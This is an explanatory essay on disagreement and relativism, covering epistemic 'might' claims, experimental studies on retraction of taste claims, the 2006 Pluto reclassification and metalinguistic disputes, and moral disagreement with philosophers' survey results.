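But on this theory Sally has only said "For all I know, Joe is in Boston", and you wouldn't call that false. The theory also fails to explain why it would be natural for Sally to say she was wrong when George tells her that he has just seen Joe in Berkeley. By contrast, if somebody tells you there is a rumour that you are leaving California and you deny that you are leaving, they have nothing to take back, because there really was a rumour.

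We could count George's knowledge as well as Sally's. That would explain why she defers to him, but not your reaction, since you weren't part of the conversation and would have reacted the same way to a recording of it a year later. To make every such reaction correct, the group whose knowledge counts would have to include everyone who will ever consider the claim. But then Sally wouldn't have been justified in making it, because she couldn't know what all those people would know.

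Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the truth of a "might" claim also depends on evidence that a practicable investigation would uncover. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. The log shows that the wreck is at least 30 miles further south. Nobody knew this, but Hacking thinks the mate spoke falsely because checking the log properly would have revealed it. MacFarlane replies that the mate could sensibly say that the wreck might be here or might be further south, and suggest checking the log to eliminate one of the two. On Hacking's theory, the mate would be admitting that something he had just asserted might be false, which ought to sound much odder than it does.

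On Paul Teller's version, what might be the case depends on what the members of a group know between them. Suppose one detective knows that the victim's nephew was ten miles from the scene all evening, and another knows that the murder took place between 7 and 8 p.m. Together they can clear the nephew, so Teller thinks they were wrong to suppose that he might have done it. But if each knew that the other had evidence he lacked, Teller's version implies that it would have been rash to call the nephew a possible murderer before they compared notes, and that doesn't seem rash.

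All these repairs have the same problem. People seem to need only their own evidence to claim that something might be so, but they seem to judge such claims by whatever they know at the time of judging. *Epistemic Modals in Context* (Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson 2005) concludes that no contextualist theory can fit the judgements speakers naturally make, and that a relativist theory is the best option. MacFarlane independently reached much the same view. In his version, an utterance of "it might be that p" is true as assessed by a particular person if and only if what that person knows does not rule out p.

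Sally's claim is then true as she assesses it when she speaks, and false as you assess it. Once George has told her about Joe, it is false as she assesses it too, so she has to take it back, though she did nothing improper in making it. The theory treats her like someone who praises liquorice at twenty and can't bear it at forty, except that her evidence has changed rather than her taste.

### How contextualists answer

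Von Fintel and Gillies (2008), in *CIA Leaks*, defend the older view that the speaker's context determines whose evidence matters. They begin by denying that people always retract "might" claims. If Alex says the keys might be in the drawer, and Billy looks and complains that they aren't, Alex can reasonably answer that she only said they might be there, and that they might have been.

They also doubt that "That's false" has to be about the whole of Sally's claim. The natural objection to "I think it's raining" is "No, it isn't", which concerns the weather and not the speaker's state of mind. Likewise, you may be denying only that Joe is in Boston. MacFarlane replies that Sally never said that Joe was in Boston, so if she admits she was wrong, she must mean wrong about what she did say.

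Relativism also makes some predictions that seem plainly wrong. Suppose you glimpse a card as somebody puts it in an envelope, see that it is a black face card, and say it might be the King of Spades. Ten years later we open the envelope and find the Jack of Clubs. According to relativism, your remark is false as we now assess it, but it would be silly to tell you so. Or suppose Sally knows only that Joe is in one of two cities, and says he might be in Boston or he might be in New York. Her remark implies that each city is possible, so according to relativism George, who knows Joe is in New York, should judge it false, but nobody would expect him to object.

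Von Fintel and Gillies suggest that a bare "might" leaves open whether it concerns the speaker's evidence, a group's, or all the evidence available to that group. The speaker only has to be able to defend the weakest of these readings, while listeners may take a stronger one and reject it. Sally can therefore retreat to "I only meant for all I knew", but she often won't bother, because what everybody cares about is where Joe is.

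This explains the mixed reactions better than a theory that requires everyone to retract. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because a theory that lets people either stand by a claim or withdraw it is hard to refute by observing them.

### Do people think that Sally spoke falsely?

Philosophers had relied mostly on their own reactions to these stories. In *Epistemic modals and context*, Knobe and Yalcin (2014) presented the stories to members of the public in four online experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

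In the first experiment, 130 people read about Fat Tony, a mobster who fakes his death and plants convincing evidence of it. On television, one expert says that Fat Tony is dead, and a more cautious expert says that he might be. Each participant rated one statement, either that one expert's claim was true or that it was false. Although all the participants knew that Fat Tony was alive, they were significantly more inclined to call the cautious expert's claim true than false. In the second experiment, with 123 people, Fat Tony watched the programme and gave the verdict himself, as in the usual eavesdropper stories. The result was a little closer to what relativists expect, but participants still leaned towards "true".

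The third experiment tested retraction. In the story, new evidence shows that Fat Tony is alive, and both experts say "I was wrong." The 82 participants agreed that the first expert was right to say this, but gave the same statement about the cautious expert only a middling rating.

The last experiment used MacFarlane's own story about Sally and George, with 159 participants. Some were asked whether Sally's claim was false, and others whether it would be appropriate for her to take it back. When Sally had said that Joe was in Boston, the ratings for the two questions were similar. When she had said only that he might be, participants strongly agreed that it would be appropriate to take the claim back, but did not strongly agree that it was false.

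So people can take something back without calling it false. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that Sally may be withdrawing her remark's effect on the conversation, which was to make Boston a possibility worth considering. People can also take back commands and questions, which can't be false. This doesn't refute relativism, as they acknowledge, but it undermines the argument for relativism that relies on what ordinary speakers call true and false.

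Later experiments on "might" have had mixed results. Khoo and Phillips (2017) report evidence against the existing versions of both contextualism and relativism, while Beddor and Egan report results that favour a more flexible relativism. Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, finds further evidence against the relativist's account of speakers' intuitions.

### Do people take back claims about taste?

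MacFarlane's retraction rule *requires* people to take back their praise of a food they no longer like. Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, tested this with MacFarlane's fish sticks example. At five, John loves fish sticks and calls them delicious. Twenty years later he no longer likes them, and his sister tells him either that what he said was false or that he is required to take it back. Participants rated their agreement with her on the same seven-point scale.

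The first experiment kept 164 participants after exclusions, some of whom read a similar story about the fun of building sandcastles. Mean agreement was 2.24 that John's remark about fish sticks was false and 2.77 that he had to retract it, both well below the midpoint of 4. Twenty years may be too long to hold someone to a remark about food, so a second experiment, with 87 participants, used a man who stops liking salmon within a few weeks. The means were 2.41 for falsity and 2.51 for retraction.

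A third experiment, with 297 participants, added two comparison cases. In one the speaker's tastes never change, and in the other he dislikes the thing all along but praises it anyway. The means across the three stories were:

| Speaker's tastes | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then and still does | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Liked it then but no longer does | 1.72 | 2.05 |
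| Disliked it then and still does | 5.96 | 4.25 |

If relativism were right, the middle row should resemble the bottom one. It is much closer to the top one.

Kneer also concludes from the bottom row that there may be no rule requiring retraction at all, because participants neither agreed nor disagreed that the speaker had to withdraw a claim even when it was false from the start. That is a lot to infer from one number. "Required" is a strong word for a child's remark about food, and participants may have been thinking of social or moral duties, not rules of language. But the wording can't explain why they gave such a low rating to the speaker whose tastes had changed, since they answered the same question about him.

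Dinges and Zakkou (2020), in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, avoided words such as "required" by asking people what they would say themselves. Their 289 participants imagined trying a bubblegum and telling a friend whether it was tasty. They then imagined that, a few weeks later, their tastes had reversed and the friend reminded them of the remark. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to reply that what they had said was true, and how likely to reply that it was false.

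People who had gone from disliking Yumble to liking it gave "false" an average of 54 and "true" 38. Those who had gone the other way gave "false" 43 and "true" 47, which is not a significant difference. The typical participant had a firm opinion, rating one reply more than 50 points above the other, but the averages are middling because participants disagreed about which reply to rate higher.

A second experiment, with 251 participants, replaced "isn't tasty" with "tastes bad", in case people had just been avoiding a negative sentence, and found the same pattern. A third, with 252, replaced "Yumble is tasty" with "I find Yumble tasty". Participants clearly preferred to say that this earlier remark was true, so they had understood the task. Dinges and Zakkou conclude that "tasty" is ambiguous. Sometimes it means "tasty to me", as contextualists think, and sometimes it works as relativists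 think.

In *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, Kneer (2022) objects that neither reply was popular on average, and blames the wording. The contextualist's reply, "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty", is awkward. Three new experiments with different wording supported contextualism. In the same chapter, Kneer repeats Knobe and Yalcin's test of Sally's "might". People again found it appropriate for her to take her claim back, but disagreed that she was required to.

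On balance, the experiments count against the retraction rule as MacFarlane states it. People often allow a speaker to withdraw a "might" claim once the possibility has been ruled out, but they generally don't require it, and they are even less likely to require it after a change of taste. Dinges and Zakkou's results are the best evidence that some people judge their old remarks by their new tastes, but they don't support a rule that binds everyone. Wyatt and Ulatowski (2024), in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, also find problems in MacFarlane's account of why retraction matters to this debate.

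### Open questions with one answer

These experiments concern the word "might" and don't bear on where Joe is. Relativists and contextualists disagree about whether Sally's remark is false as you assess it, but both think that Joe either is in Boston or isn't, whatever anybody knows. That is the main difference from the liquorice case. Sally and George could learn everything about each other's evidence and still not know where Joe is, whereas Anna and Tom might have nothing left to find out once they knew everything about each other's tastes.

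So two people can both speak properly about a question even though only one is right, as when the brother and sister disagreed about whether Uncle Jack was coming to lunch.

A question can also stay open for a long time without becoming a matter of taste. People once thought that Goldbach's conjecture might fail for some even number below 10^17. As MacFarlane notes, computers have since checked all of those numbers, and the conjecture holds for every one, as it did before anyone checked. Someone who bet on an exception at long enough odds might have been reasonable, but they would still have been wrong.

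Contextualists and assessment relativists disagree about a mathematician's claim in 2025 that VP might equal VNP. A contextualist can say that the claim was true, because it concerned what was known then. An assessment relativist has to call it false as we now assess it. MacFarlane says the same about people who once thought that Goldbach's conjecture might fail for some number below 10^17, since computers have now checked all of those numbers. But "VP equals VNP" is not true for anybody on either theory, in 2025 or later.

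A language model whose training data ended before somebody settled a question is in Sally's position. If it says the question is open, it may be reporting its evidence correctly even though its user knows the answer. It can avoid misleading the user by saying how recent its information is. Von Fintel and Gillies point out that nobody feels pressed to retract a statement that begins "As far as I know at the moment". Once the user supplies the proof or the model finds it, the model should give the answer rather than keep calling the question open or say that it depends on one's perspective.

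### Scoring two forecasters

Probabilities let us separate good judgement from getting the right answer. Suppose Joe spends half his Mondays in Boston and half in Berkeley. Anna sees his car outside his house in Berkeley, and on past Mondays when it was there, Joe was in Boston 30% of the time. Tom sees a Boston meeting in Joe's calendar, and on past Mondays with such an entry, Joe was in Boston 70% of the time. Anna and Tom are each asked how likely Joe is to be in Boston today. Anna says 30% and Tom says 70%, and each has drawn the right conclusion from their evidence.

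The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from what happened, so lower scores are better. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast that Joe is in Boston | Score if he is | Score if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Anna) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% (Tom) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

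Joe turns out to be in Boston, so Tom scores 0.09 and Anna 0.49. Tom's forecast was more accurate, but this doesn't show that he is the better forecaster. Across a hundred Mondays on which Anna sees the car and says 30%, she can expect to score 0.49 on thirty and 0.09 on seventy, an average of 0.21. Tom's average across a hundred Mondays with a calendar entry is also 0.21. If Anna had said 10% each time, her average would have risen to 0.25, and the worse score would have been due to a fault in her judgement.

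The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster thinks the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster who believes 30% can't expect to gain by saying 50% to look neutral.

Anna and Tom would also benefit from sharing their evidence, since their disagreement is a sign that each has evidence the other lacks. The odds that Joe is in Boston are 3 to 7 given the car and 7 to 3 given the calendar. If the two clues are independent once we know where Joe is, the odds given both are even, so Anna and Tom should both move to 50%.

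None of this works for "liquorice is tasty", because no later event would determine whether we put 1 or 0 into the formula. Even an absolutist, who thinks there is a fact, has no agreed way to check it. But once Tom has tried a particular brand, anyone can score a forecast that he will like it.

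## "Pluto is not a planet": disputes about how to use a word

Anna and Tom could settle where Joe was by finding out more. But suppose Anna says Pluto is a planet and Tom says it isn't. They may already agree about Pluto's mass, shape and orbit, and no further observation seems likely to end the argument.

### The 2006 decision

In 2005 astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune. Eris has about a third more mass than Pluto (Pearson 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*), so if Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too. The question went to the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming objects in space.

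On 24 August 2006, members at the IAU's general assembly in Prague voted for a definition. According to the IAU (2006), a planet is a body that:

- orbits the Sun
- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

The IAU classed Pluto as a dwarf planet, a new category for round bodies that orbit the Sun, aren't satellites and haven't cleared their neighbourhoods. Pluto hasn't cleared its neighbourhood because it lies in the Kuiper Belt, a vast swarm of bodies on similar orbits. Its reclassification left eight planets. The vote didn't oblige anyone to speak differently, since IAU resolutions are non-binding, as the IAU (2006) had explained the week before.

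Many planetary scientists objected. Two months later the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), their professional body in the United States, told teachers that some were protesting about how the IAU had drafted the resolutions and run the vote. The argument picked up again in April 2026, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted to make Pluto a planet again. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne, interviewed in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026), counts Pluto as a planet, along with Eris, Ceres and several other bodies.

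These critics mostly want to classify a body by what it is like rather than by where it orbits. Brown (2026) replies in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet* that the Moon is also round, is 50 per cent larger than Pluto and once had volcanoes. By one count, ignoring orbits would also make planets of 17 moons of the outer planets, an asteroid and between 10 and 200 objects in the Kuiper Belt. Brown, who discovered seven of those distant objects, thinks that anyone who denies that the Moon is a planet already accepts that orbits matter. That seems right, but it doesn't show that clearing an orbit matters. A critic could exclude the Moon because it orbits the Earth and still count Pluto and Eris as planets.

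Brown and Byrne don't disagree about what Pluto is like. Byrne says that "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto," and Brown thinks Pluto is an intriguing world that deserves exploration whatever people call it.

### Disagreeing by using a word differently

Suppose Anna says that Pluto is a planet and Tom says that it isn't. If Anna calls any round body that orbits the Sun a planet, and Tom follows the IAU's definition, they may both be saying something true. Plunkett and Sundell argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that they can still disagree.

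People can disagree about something that neither of them has literally said. Suppose one student says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and another says, "No, there are two." According to a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first student has also conveyed that there is only one proton, which is false.

A speaker can convey information about a word in this way. In an example from the linguist Chris Barker, you are at a party where everyone can see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is. You ask what counts as tall in this country, and somebody answers, "Feynman is tall." Since you can already see his height, you learn only how people there use "tall". If another guest replied that Feynman isn't tall, the two would be disagreeing about the local standard, and one of them would probably be wrong.

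Sometimes a word has no settled standard that a speaker could get wrong. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, have tasted the same chilli, and he calls it spicy while she says it isn't. Plunkett and Sundell think the cooks are deciding what should count as spicy. The decision matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word to argue about how it should be used.

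Such disputes can also involve words whose standards shift less obviously than those of "tall" or "spicy". The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast he was and what he had won, but only one applied "athlete" to animals. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that disputes about Pluto work similarly. Anna conveys that we should use "planet" to include Pluto, and Tom conveys that we shouldn't. They really do disagree, because we can't do both.

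Contextualists can use this idea to answer the complaint that, on their view, Anna and Tom don't really disagree about liquorice. Sundell applied it to taste in 2011. Each speaker may be saying something true by their own standard while also recommending that standard. If so, disagreement isn't evidence that people mean the same thing by "tasty", and relativists need another argument. The idea also explains why such disputes last, since people can know all the facts and still want to use a word differently.

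MacFarlane objected to similar proposals on the grounds that people can disagree without ever talking to each other. Plunkett and Sundell reply that two people can have incompatible views about which concept to use before they meet. This reply works well for Pluto, because astronomers everywhere need a shared vocabulary. It is less convincing for liquorice, because Anna has no obvious need to share a standard of tastiness with a stranger in China.

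### Banning the word

Some disputes about words disappear once people notice that they are using the same words in different senses. William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side, and asked whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it.

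The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He offers a test:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, settling the new sentence either way should settle the old one.
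3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

Suppose two people disagree about whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995 of killing his ex-wife, was a murderer. If we ban the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he attacked her with a knife. He either did or didn't, and we can't find out which by deciding how to use words.

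If we ban "planet" and "dwarf planet", Anna and Tom agree that Pluto is round, orbits the Sun and has many neighbours. If we instead give each meaning its own name, they agree that Pluto is a "round-planet" but not an "IAU-planet". Chalmers thinks it may be hard to find any other disagreement about Pluto itself.

Anna and Tom may still disagree about whether scientists should respect tradition, or whether astronomical terms should be as useful to science as possible. Chalmers doesn't count these disagreements as part of the dispute about Pluto, because they affect it only by affecting what each thinks "planet" should mean. So his view that the dispute is verbal is compatible with Plunkett and Sundell's claim that it is a real disagreement about usage. He also accepts that usage can matter a great deal, for instance when a court decides what counts as murder.

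A verbal dispute can also involve a mistake. Suppose Anna uses "planet" to mean whatever astronomers mean by it, and astronomers follow the IAU's definition. Then her claim that Pluto is a planet is false, even though her only mistake is about what the word means.

The test can fail if banning a word leaves people unable to say what they disagree about. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, its speakers couldn't state a moral disagreement without it, but they might still have one. Chalmers thinks that in English this problem arises only for words that express very basic concepts.

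### The purpose of the conversation

Philosophers often sort disputes by their key words. They assume that people can disagree faultlessly about whether *The Office* is funny, but not about whether Ricky Gervais is its author. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues that the kind of dispute depends on why people are talking, and that the same word can produce either kind.

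He adapts an example from the philosopher Mark Richard. Mary has won a million dollars in a lottery. Didi says that Mary is rich, and Naomi, in a separate conversation, says that she isn't. Davies varies their purposes and reaches these verdicts:

| Didi's purpose | Naomi's purpose | Do they disagree? | Is either mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle talk about whether rich people deserve their money | The same | Yes | No |
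| Finding someone to replace a burgled family's Christmas presents | Finding a buyer for a $98 million flat | No | No |
| Finding someone to replace the presents | The same | Yes | Naomi is |
| Idle talk about whether rich people deserve their money | Finding a rich person for a curious friend to meet | Yes | No |
| Idle talk about whether rich people deserve their money | Finding a buyer for the flat | No | No |

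Davies calls a purpose permissive if it lets people draw the line either so that Mary counts as rich or so that she doesn't. He concludes that two people can disagree faultlessly only if both have permissive purposes. The purpose of finding someone to replace the presents isn't permissive, because anyone with a spare million dollars can afford them.

The third row is the most persuasive. Naomi has made a mistake that could leave the family without their presents, and she can't excuse it by saying that a million dollars doesn't seem like much to her.

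The first row is more doubtful. If Didi and Naomi each explained where they draw the line between rich and not rich, they might decide that they had never disagreed. Davies replies that people can disagree precisely because they draw a line in different places. The Russian government says that Estonia freely voted to join the Soviet Union, and the Estonian government says, correctly, that the Soviet Union occupied it. The two governments still disagree, even though they probably differ over what a free vote requires. But much depends on what happened to Estonia, so the example doesn't show that Didi and Naomi still disagree when nothing depends on whether Mary is rich.

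Davies finds the same pattern with "funny", which everybody counts as a subjective word. Two scouts watch a comedian for clubs whose audiences have different senses of humour. One tells his boss that she isn't funny, and the other tells his that she is. Both are right, and they don't disagree. When they later tell their friends what they personally thought of her, they can disagree without either being mistaken. If they had worked for the same club, one of them would have given his boss bad advice.

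Even "taller" can be used like a word for a matter of taste. People shrink slightly during the day as the discs in their spines compress. Ana, who has a broken leg and spends most of the day lying down, measures a centimetre taller than Cat against a wall, but Cat would be taller if both had been lying down all day. Davies thinks that friends who are only bantering could disagree about which girl is taller without either side being wrong.

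So no list of subjective words can sort questions reliably. Davies acknowledges experiments in which people who read an exchange without context respond differently to different kinds of word. He suggests that each word brings a typical situation to mind. A list might therefore provide a reasonable first guess about what somebody is asking, but the purpose of the conversation can show that guess to be wrong.

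His argument also creates a problem for relativists and defenders of metalinguistic negotiation. Relativists would have to let the context decide whether the speaker's or the assessor's standard counts, rather than build this into the meaning of a word. Plunkett and Sundell say people negotiate over how to use a word because its use has practical consequences, but those consequences often settle how people should use it. If Oscar and Callie are cooking for guests who can't stand hot food, one of them may be wrong to deny that the chilli is spicy.

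### "We're not arguing about words"

Many people would deny that their argument is about language, an objection that Plunkett and Sundell (2021) take up in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error*. Someone who says that waterboarding is torture is worried about what happens to prisoners, and may be annoyed to hear that she is discussing how to use the word "torture".

In their 2013 paper, Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers often have mistaken views about how language works, and can't be expected to have reliable intuitions about such a fine distinction. They also separate the topic of a dispute from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Similarly, people may argue about how to use "athlete" because they disagree about whether a horse deserves that sort of honour. In *Metalinguistic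 Negotiation and Matters of Language*, a response to Herman Cappelen, they add that speakers often rightly care more about these issues than about the meaning of a word.

This reply works well for Pluto, because Byrne accepts that the debate is partly semantic. It works less well against someone who thinks nature is already divided into kinds and that a definition can get the divisions wrong. Wong (2026) argues in *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish* that history helps to mark out natural categories, including species, minerals and planets. Chalmers treats the dispute about whales as verbal too. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, knows that a whale has lungs and warm blood but still insists that it is a fish, so he and the biologist Linnaeus needn't disagree about the animal.

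### Better and worse definitions

Even if Ishmael has the facts right, his definition is a poor one for biology. Whales descend from land mammals, and grouping them with other mammals helps to explain why they have lungs and warm blood. How well a definition serves a purpose is often a question of fact.

Astronomers who study how bodies affect one another's orbits have good reason to separate Neptune from Pluto. Those who study mountains, glaciers and atmospheres have good reason to group Pluto with other round worlds, since it has all three. Each definition can be better for its own purpose, but schoolbooks need a single list, and familiarity also matters in choosing one. Brown appeals to 500 years of usage, although people who grew up with nine planets can also appeal to what they learned. Cooper mentions a bad argument, that Pluto should stay a planet because an American discovered it,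 which has nothing to do with what the category is for.

An AI model asked whether Pluto is a planet should say that it is not one under the IAU's definition, and that some planetary scientists prefer a definition that would include it. Pluto's current classification is a fact, and a pupil who needs it for a test would get little help from "it depends what you mean by 'planet'". If somebody asks which definition is better, the model can explain what each is good for.

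Whether waterboarding is torture is a harder question. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to punish someone or obtain information. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. A model can report both definitions accurately without addressing whether waterboarding is permissible, which is usually why people ask. Choosing between the definitions then requires a moral judgement about how to treat prisoners.

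## "Eating meat is wrong": whether moral disagreement can be faultless

Anna says eating meat is wrong, and Tom says it isn't. Suppose they are talking about chicken from an ordinary farm. Both know how the birds live and die, and both could eat well without them. If they still disagree, they disagree about morals rather than farming. No further fact seems likely to settle this disagreement, so it looks a little like the one they had about liquorice.

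Moral disagreements differ from disagreements about taste, though. Tom doesn't mind if Anna eats liquorice, but Anna does mind if Tom eats chicken, and she gives him reasons to stop. The philosopher David Enoch illustrates another difference with a joke. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because there is nothing wrong with spinach except that the child dislikes it. But it isn't funny if Anna says she is glad her parents taught her to care about animals, because otherwise she would be eating them. She thinks eating chicken would have been wrong even if she had never objected to it.

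Anna's reaction is a problem for the crude view that an act is wrong only if the person doing it disapproves of it. More careful relativists can explain her reaction, because she may be applying her present standard to the life she might have led.

### Five views of the same dispute

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks of them. Naturalist realists identify wrongness with something that science could study, such as causing avoidable suffering, while non-naturalists think it is a further kind of fact. On both views, either Anna or Tom has a false belief.

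Realism is a form of absolutism, but an absolutist needn't be a realist. Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as being rational and well informed. If everyone would agree under those conditions that eating chicken is wrong, Tom is mistaken, even though the truth depends partly on what people would think.

Gilbert Harman, the best-known defender of contextualist relativism in ethics, compared wrongness with motion. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the track and at rest relative to her seat, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. Harman held that an act is likewise wrong only relative to a moral framework, which comes from an implicit agreement among members of a group. If Anna and Tom accept different frameworks, both can speak truly. If they share one, either could be wrong about what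 it implies. For example, both may accept that nobody should hurt an animal without a good reason, but Tom may never have considered whether liking chicken is one.

Harman offered relativism as a charitable way of finding something true in what ordinary speakers say, not as a claim that they have frameworks in mind. As an account of what they mean, it has the same difficulty explaining disagreement as contextualism about taste. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who apply their word for "good" to bold people who collect scalps, while the missionary applies "good" to gentle people who collect none. If each meant only "good by my people's standards", they would not be disagreeing, but Hare thought they plainly were.

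Assessment relativists treat "wrong" the way they treat "tasty", with moral standards in place of tastes, so on their view Anna and Tom do contradict each other.

Expressivists say that Anna is expressing disapproval. A. J. Ayer thought that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" says no more than "You stole that money" said in a tone of horror. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, wanted to keep the word "true". They think that "It's true that eating meat is wrong" adds nothing to "Eating meat is wrong", so anyone willing to say the second can say the first. Anna can then call Tom mistaken, which again expresses a moral attitude.

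Expressivists rely on disagreement in attitude, which ordinary speakers seem to recognise. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* reports two preregistered studies in which English speakers described people as disagreeing when their intentions clashed but their beliefs didn't.

Error theorists follow J. L. Mackie, who thought that moral claims are meant to state objective facts and that there are no such facts. On this view, Anna's claim is false. Tom is right if he means only that her claim is false, but wrong if he means that eating meat is morally permissible, because that is also a claim about a moral fact.

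| View | Is there a correct answer? | Who is mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, the same one for everybody | Either Anna or Tom |
| Contextualist relativism | Only relative to a moral framework | Neither, if each is right about their own framework |
| Assessment relativism | Yes for each person who asks, but not the same one for everybody | Tom, as Anna assesses it, and Anna, as Tom assesses it |
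| Ayer's expressivism | No | Neither, because neither says anything true or false |
| Blackburn's expressivism | Anyone who takes a moral position can say yes | Tom, according to Anna, and Anna, according to Tom |
| Error theory | Yes: eating meat is not wrong, because nothing is | Anna, and also Tom if he means that it is permissible |

### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

People have argued about eating animals since ancient Greece. Mackie thought that lasting disagreements of this kind count against moral realism. People's moral views tend to follow the way they live. Those who grow up among monogamous couples usually approve of monogamy, and it seems implausible that their society became monogamous because its members detected that monogamy was right. If there were moral facts and people could detect them, we might expect opinions to converge over time, as they did about the motion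 of the planets.

Realists reply, first, that many disagreements that look moral are really about non-moral facts. James Rachels imagined a society that refuses to eat cows because it believes that human souls return in the bodies of animals. Its members agree with us that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, and disagree only about whether a cow could be her. People who disagree about eating fish may likewise disagree about whether fish feel pain.

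Self-interest also distorts judgement. Tom enjoys chicken, and discovering that he shouldn't eat it would be inconvenient for him. If enough people are in his position, the disagreement could last for centuries even if there is a correct answer.

Disagreement also persists on subjects where hardly anyone doubts that there is a fact, such as what the physical world is like. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which no interpretation of quantum mechanics got more than 22% support. Mackie's argument may even undermine itself. Philosophers also disagree persistently about whether there are moral facts, so if lasting disagreement showed that a question had no answer, this question would have none either.

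Some philosophers have even used moral disagreement to support realism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Disagreement*). If Anna and Tom contradict each other, there seems to be a single claim that one of them has got wrong. But assessment relativists also accept that they contradict each other, so this argument works only against contextualists.

The replies show that persistent disagreement is weak evidence against a correct answer, but they don't explain every case of it. Suppose Tom has given up chicken for his health, so he no longer has a motive for defending it, and he still thinks a bird's pain matters too little to make eating it wrong. A relativist can say that his standard differs from Anna's, while a realist has to explain what he is missing.

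Derek Parfit answered questions like this by describing a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows exactly what the agony will feel like, so he has no facts wrong, but he still seems to be making a mistake. If he is, people can be wrong about what matters without being wrong about anything else. Tom could be wrong in the same way, but his view is much less bizarre, so realists can't rely on everyone finding it absurd.

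### What philosophers think

The survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them completed it. On whether moral realism is true, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism. A more detailed question, which about a thousand people answered, produced these results:

| View of morality | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% |
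| Constructivism | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.3% |
| Another answer | 11.6% |

Relativism wasn't among the options, so the survey didn't measure how many philosophers accept it. Fewer respondents said that aesthetic value is objective (43.5%), while 40.6% said it is subjective.

The survey also asked whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances. Of the respondents, 48.0% thought eating both was permissible, 26.5% accepted only animal products, and 18.4% accepted neither. So about 45% agreed with Anna that eating meat is wrong. Among specialists in normative ethics, the study of which acts are right, about 49% agreed with her.

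Most philosophers therefore think that moral questions have correct answers, but they are almost evenly divided on whether eating meat is wrong. If the realists are right, close to half of the respondents are mistaken about meat, whichever side is correct. Those who are mistaken may still have reasoned well. When asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70.2% of respondents said yes and 19.4% said no.

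Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and the sample leaned towards analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. About four in five respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. The figures are better evidence that experts have not settled whether eating meat is wrong than that realism is true.

### What other people think

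Philosophers who defend realism often say that ordinary people already believe it. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, tested this with students at Princeton. In their first experiment, 50 students read 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes, rated how strongly they agreed with each one, and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The researchers then picked five statements, two of them moral, on which a student had a strong view, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be the one mistaken.

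Goodwin and Darley counted an answer as fully objective if the student called the statement true or false and thought one side had to be mistaken. Half of the 100 answers about morals met both conditions. In a second experiment, 76 people said whether each question could have a correct answer, instead of sorting the statements into truths and opinions. Of their 152 answers about morals, 107 (70%) were fully objective. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average objectivity was 2.70 for facts, 2.60 for morals, 1.97 for conventions and 1.43 for tastes.

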